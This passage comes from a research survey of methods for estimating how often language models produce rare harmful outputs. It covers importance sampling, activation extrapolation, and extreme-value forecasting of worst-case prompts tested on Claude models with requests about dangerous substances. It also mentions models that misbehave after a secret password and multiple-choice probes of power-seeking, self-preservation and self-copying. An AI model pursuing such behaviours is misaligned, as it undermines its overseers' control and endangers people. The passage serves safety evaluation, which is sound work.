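- Activation extrapolation uses only ordinary random inputs. It records the model's final internal activations and splits each into a part that pushes towards the target token and a remainder. If the two parts are independent, any part can go with any remainder, so 65,536 inputs give 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations in which the target token would win.

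Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. The version of importance sampling that treats positions separately worked best on the smaller models, and the version that uses a random walk worked best on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton also tried a baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate the chance that the target wins. It barely beat guessing the same probability for every token. For single tokens this gap is a margin, so the result is a reason not to fit a bell curve to a test's margins to estimate how often the unacceptable answer would win.

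The ranking depends partly on how the researchers scored the estimates. With p the true probability and q the estimate, their loss is

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. On the same benchmark, they found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high.

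Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the steps before it. Their method was more accurate than activation extrapolation when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, but less accurate when it penalized underestimates much more heavily. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

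Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it doesn't require finding an input that causes the behaviour. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A model that misbehaves only after a secret password would pose a similar problem for importance sampling. However, single tokens and random strings are very different from harmful replies to real requests.

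### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how the risk of a rare behaviour grows as a model receives more prompts. For each of several hundred prompts, they compute the elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest among many more prompts.

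The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type for the score −log(−log p). This implies that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the expected −log p of the highest-scoring prompt by the same factor.

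Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The factor is then 6/4 = 1.5, which gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |

The forecast assumes that the later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that the top ten scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. People who change their prompts in response to the model's refusals would break the first assumption.

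Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using up to 100,000 prompts requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Its forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The forecasts from Jones and colleagues' method were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If this figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

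Most of these elicitation probabilities are likelihoods of a chosen completion. For each substance, Jones and colleagues wrote one sentence containing the dangerous information and computed its probability after each prompt, which takes one run of the model. This gives the probability of one wording, which leaves out all other harmful replies. Scaling up the forecast afterwards doesn't correct for the omission. If harmful replies in the example above were 100 times as probable as the written sentence, multiplying the last forecast by 100 would give a probability of 1.67, which is impossible. Forecasting from the total probabilities of harmful replies, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², would give 0.1 for 10,000 prompts and 0.32 for 100,000.

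A smaller experiment avoided the problem by sampling replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a keyword. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. These probabilities were much larger and so easier to forecast. Angell and colleagues estimate each prompt's probability by importance sampling, which takes less computation. They used the estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were close.

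Jones and colleagues also forecast answers to two-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and copying oneself elsewhere. The prompts varied in the system prompt, the opening instructions that give the assistant its role. The elicitation probability was the probability of the letter for the misaligned action, and forecasts of its highest value were off by 0.05 on average. Because these forecasts are for the choice of a letter, they share the order and format problems of multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues also note that the answers might not match the model's behaviour on open-ended prompts.

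### How far this reaches base models

Most of the work on harmful replies has used instruction-tuned models.

| Method | What varies | Use of likelihoods | Base models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* | Completions | None | Phi-1.5 |
| Cooper and colleagues | Completions | Adds up the likelihoods of listed texts | Llama 1 13B and others, on memorised text |
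| Angell and colleagues | Completions | Weights each sample by its likelihood under two models | None |
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | Compares the target token's score with its rivals' | Three very small models |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts | Scores one written sentence or answer letter per prompt | Two, in averages that also include the assistants |

In principle, researchers can use these methods on a base model with open weights. Importance sampling may be less necessary for a base model because it has not been trained to refuse requests. If it writes a harmful continuation once in 100 samples, 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the rate to within about 10% of its value.

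Choosing the prompts is harder. A developer can forecast an assistant's failures from the requests people send it, but few people use base models directly, so there is no natural set of prompts to draw from. If a researcher writes the prompts, for example as openings of stories about AI systems, the estimated rate of harmful text applies only to those prompts. Researchers can use it to compare two base models on the same prompts, but it doesn't give the rate for an assistant later trained from either model.
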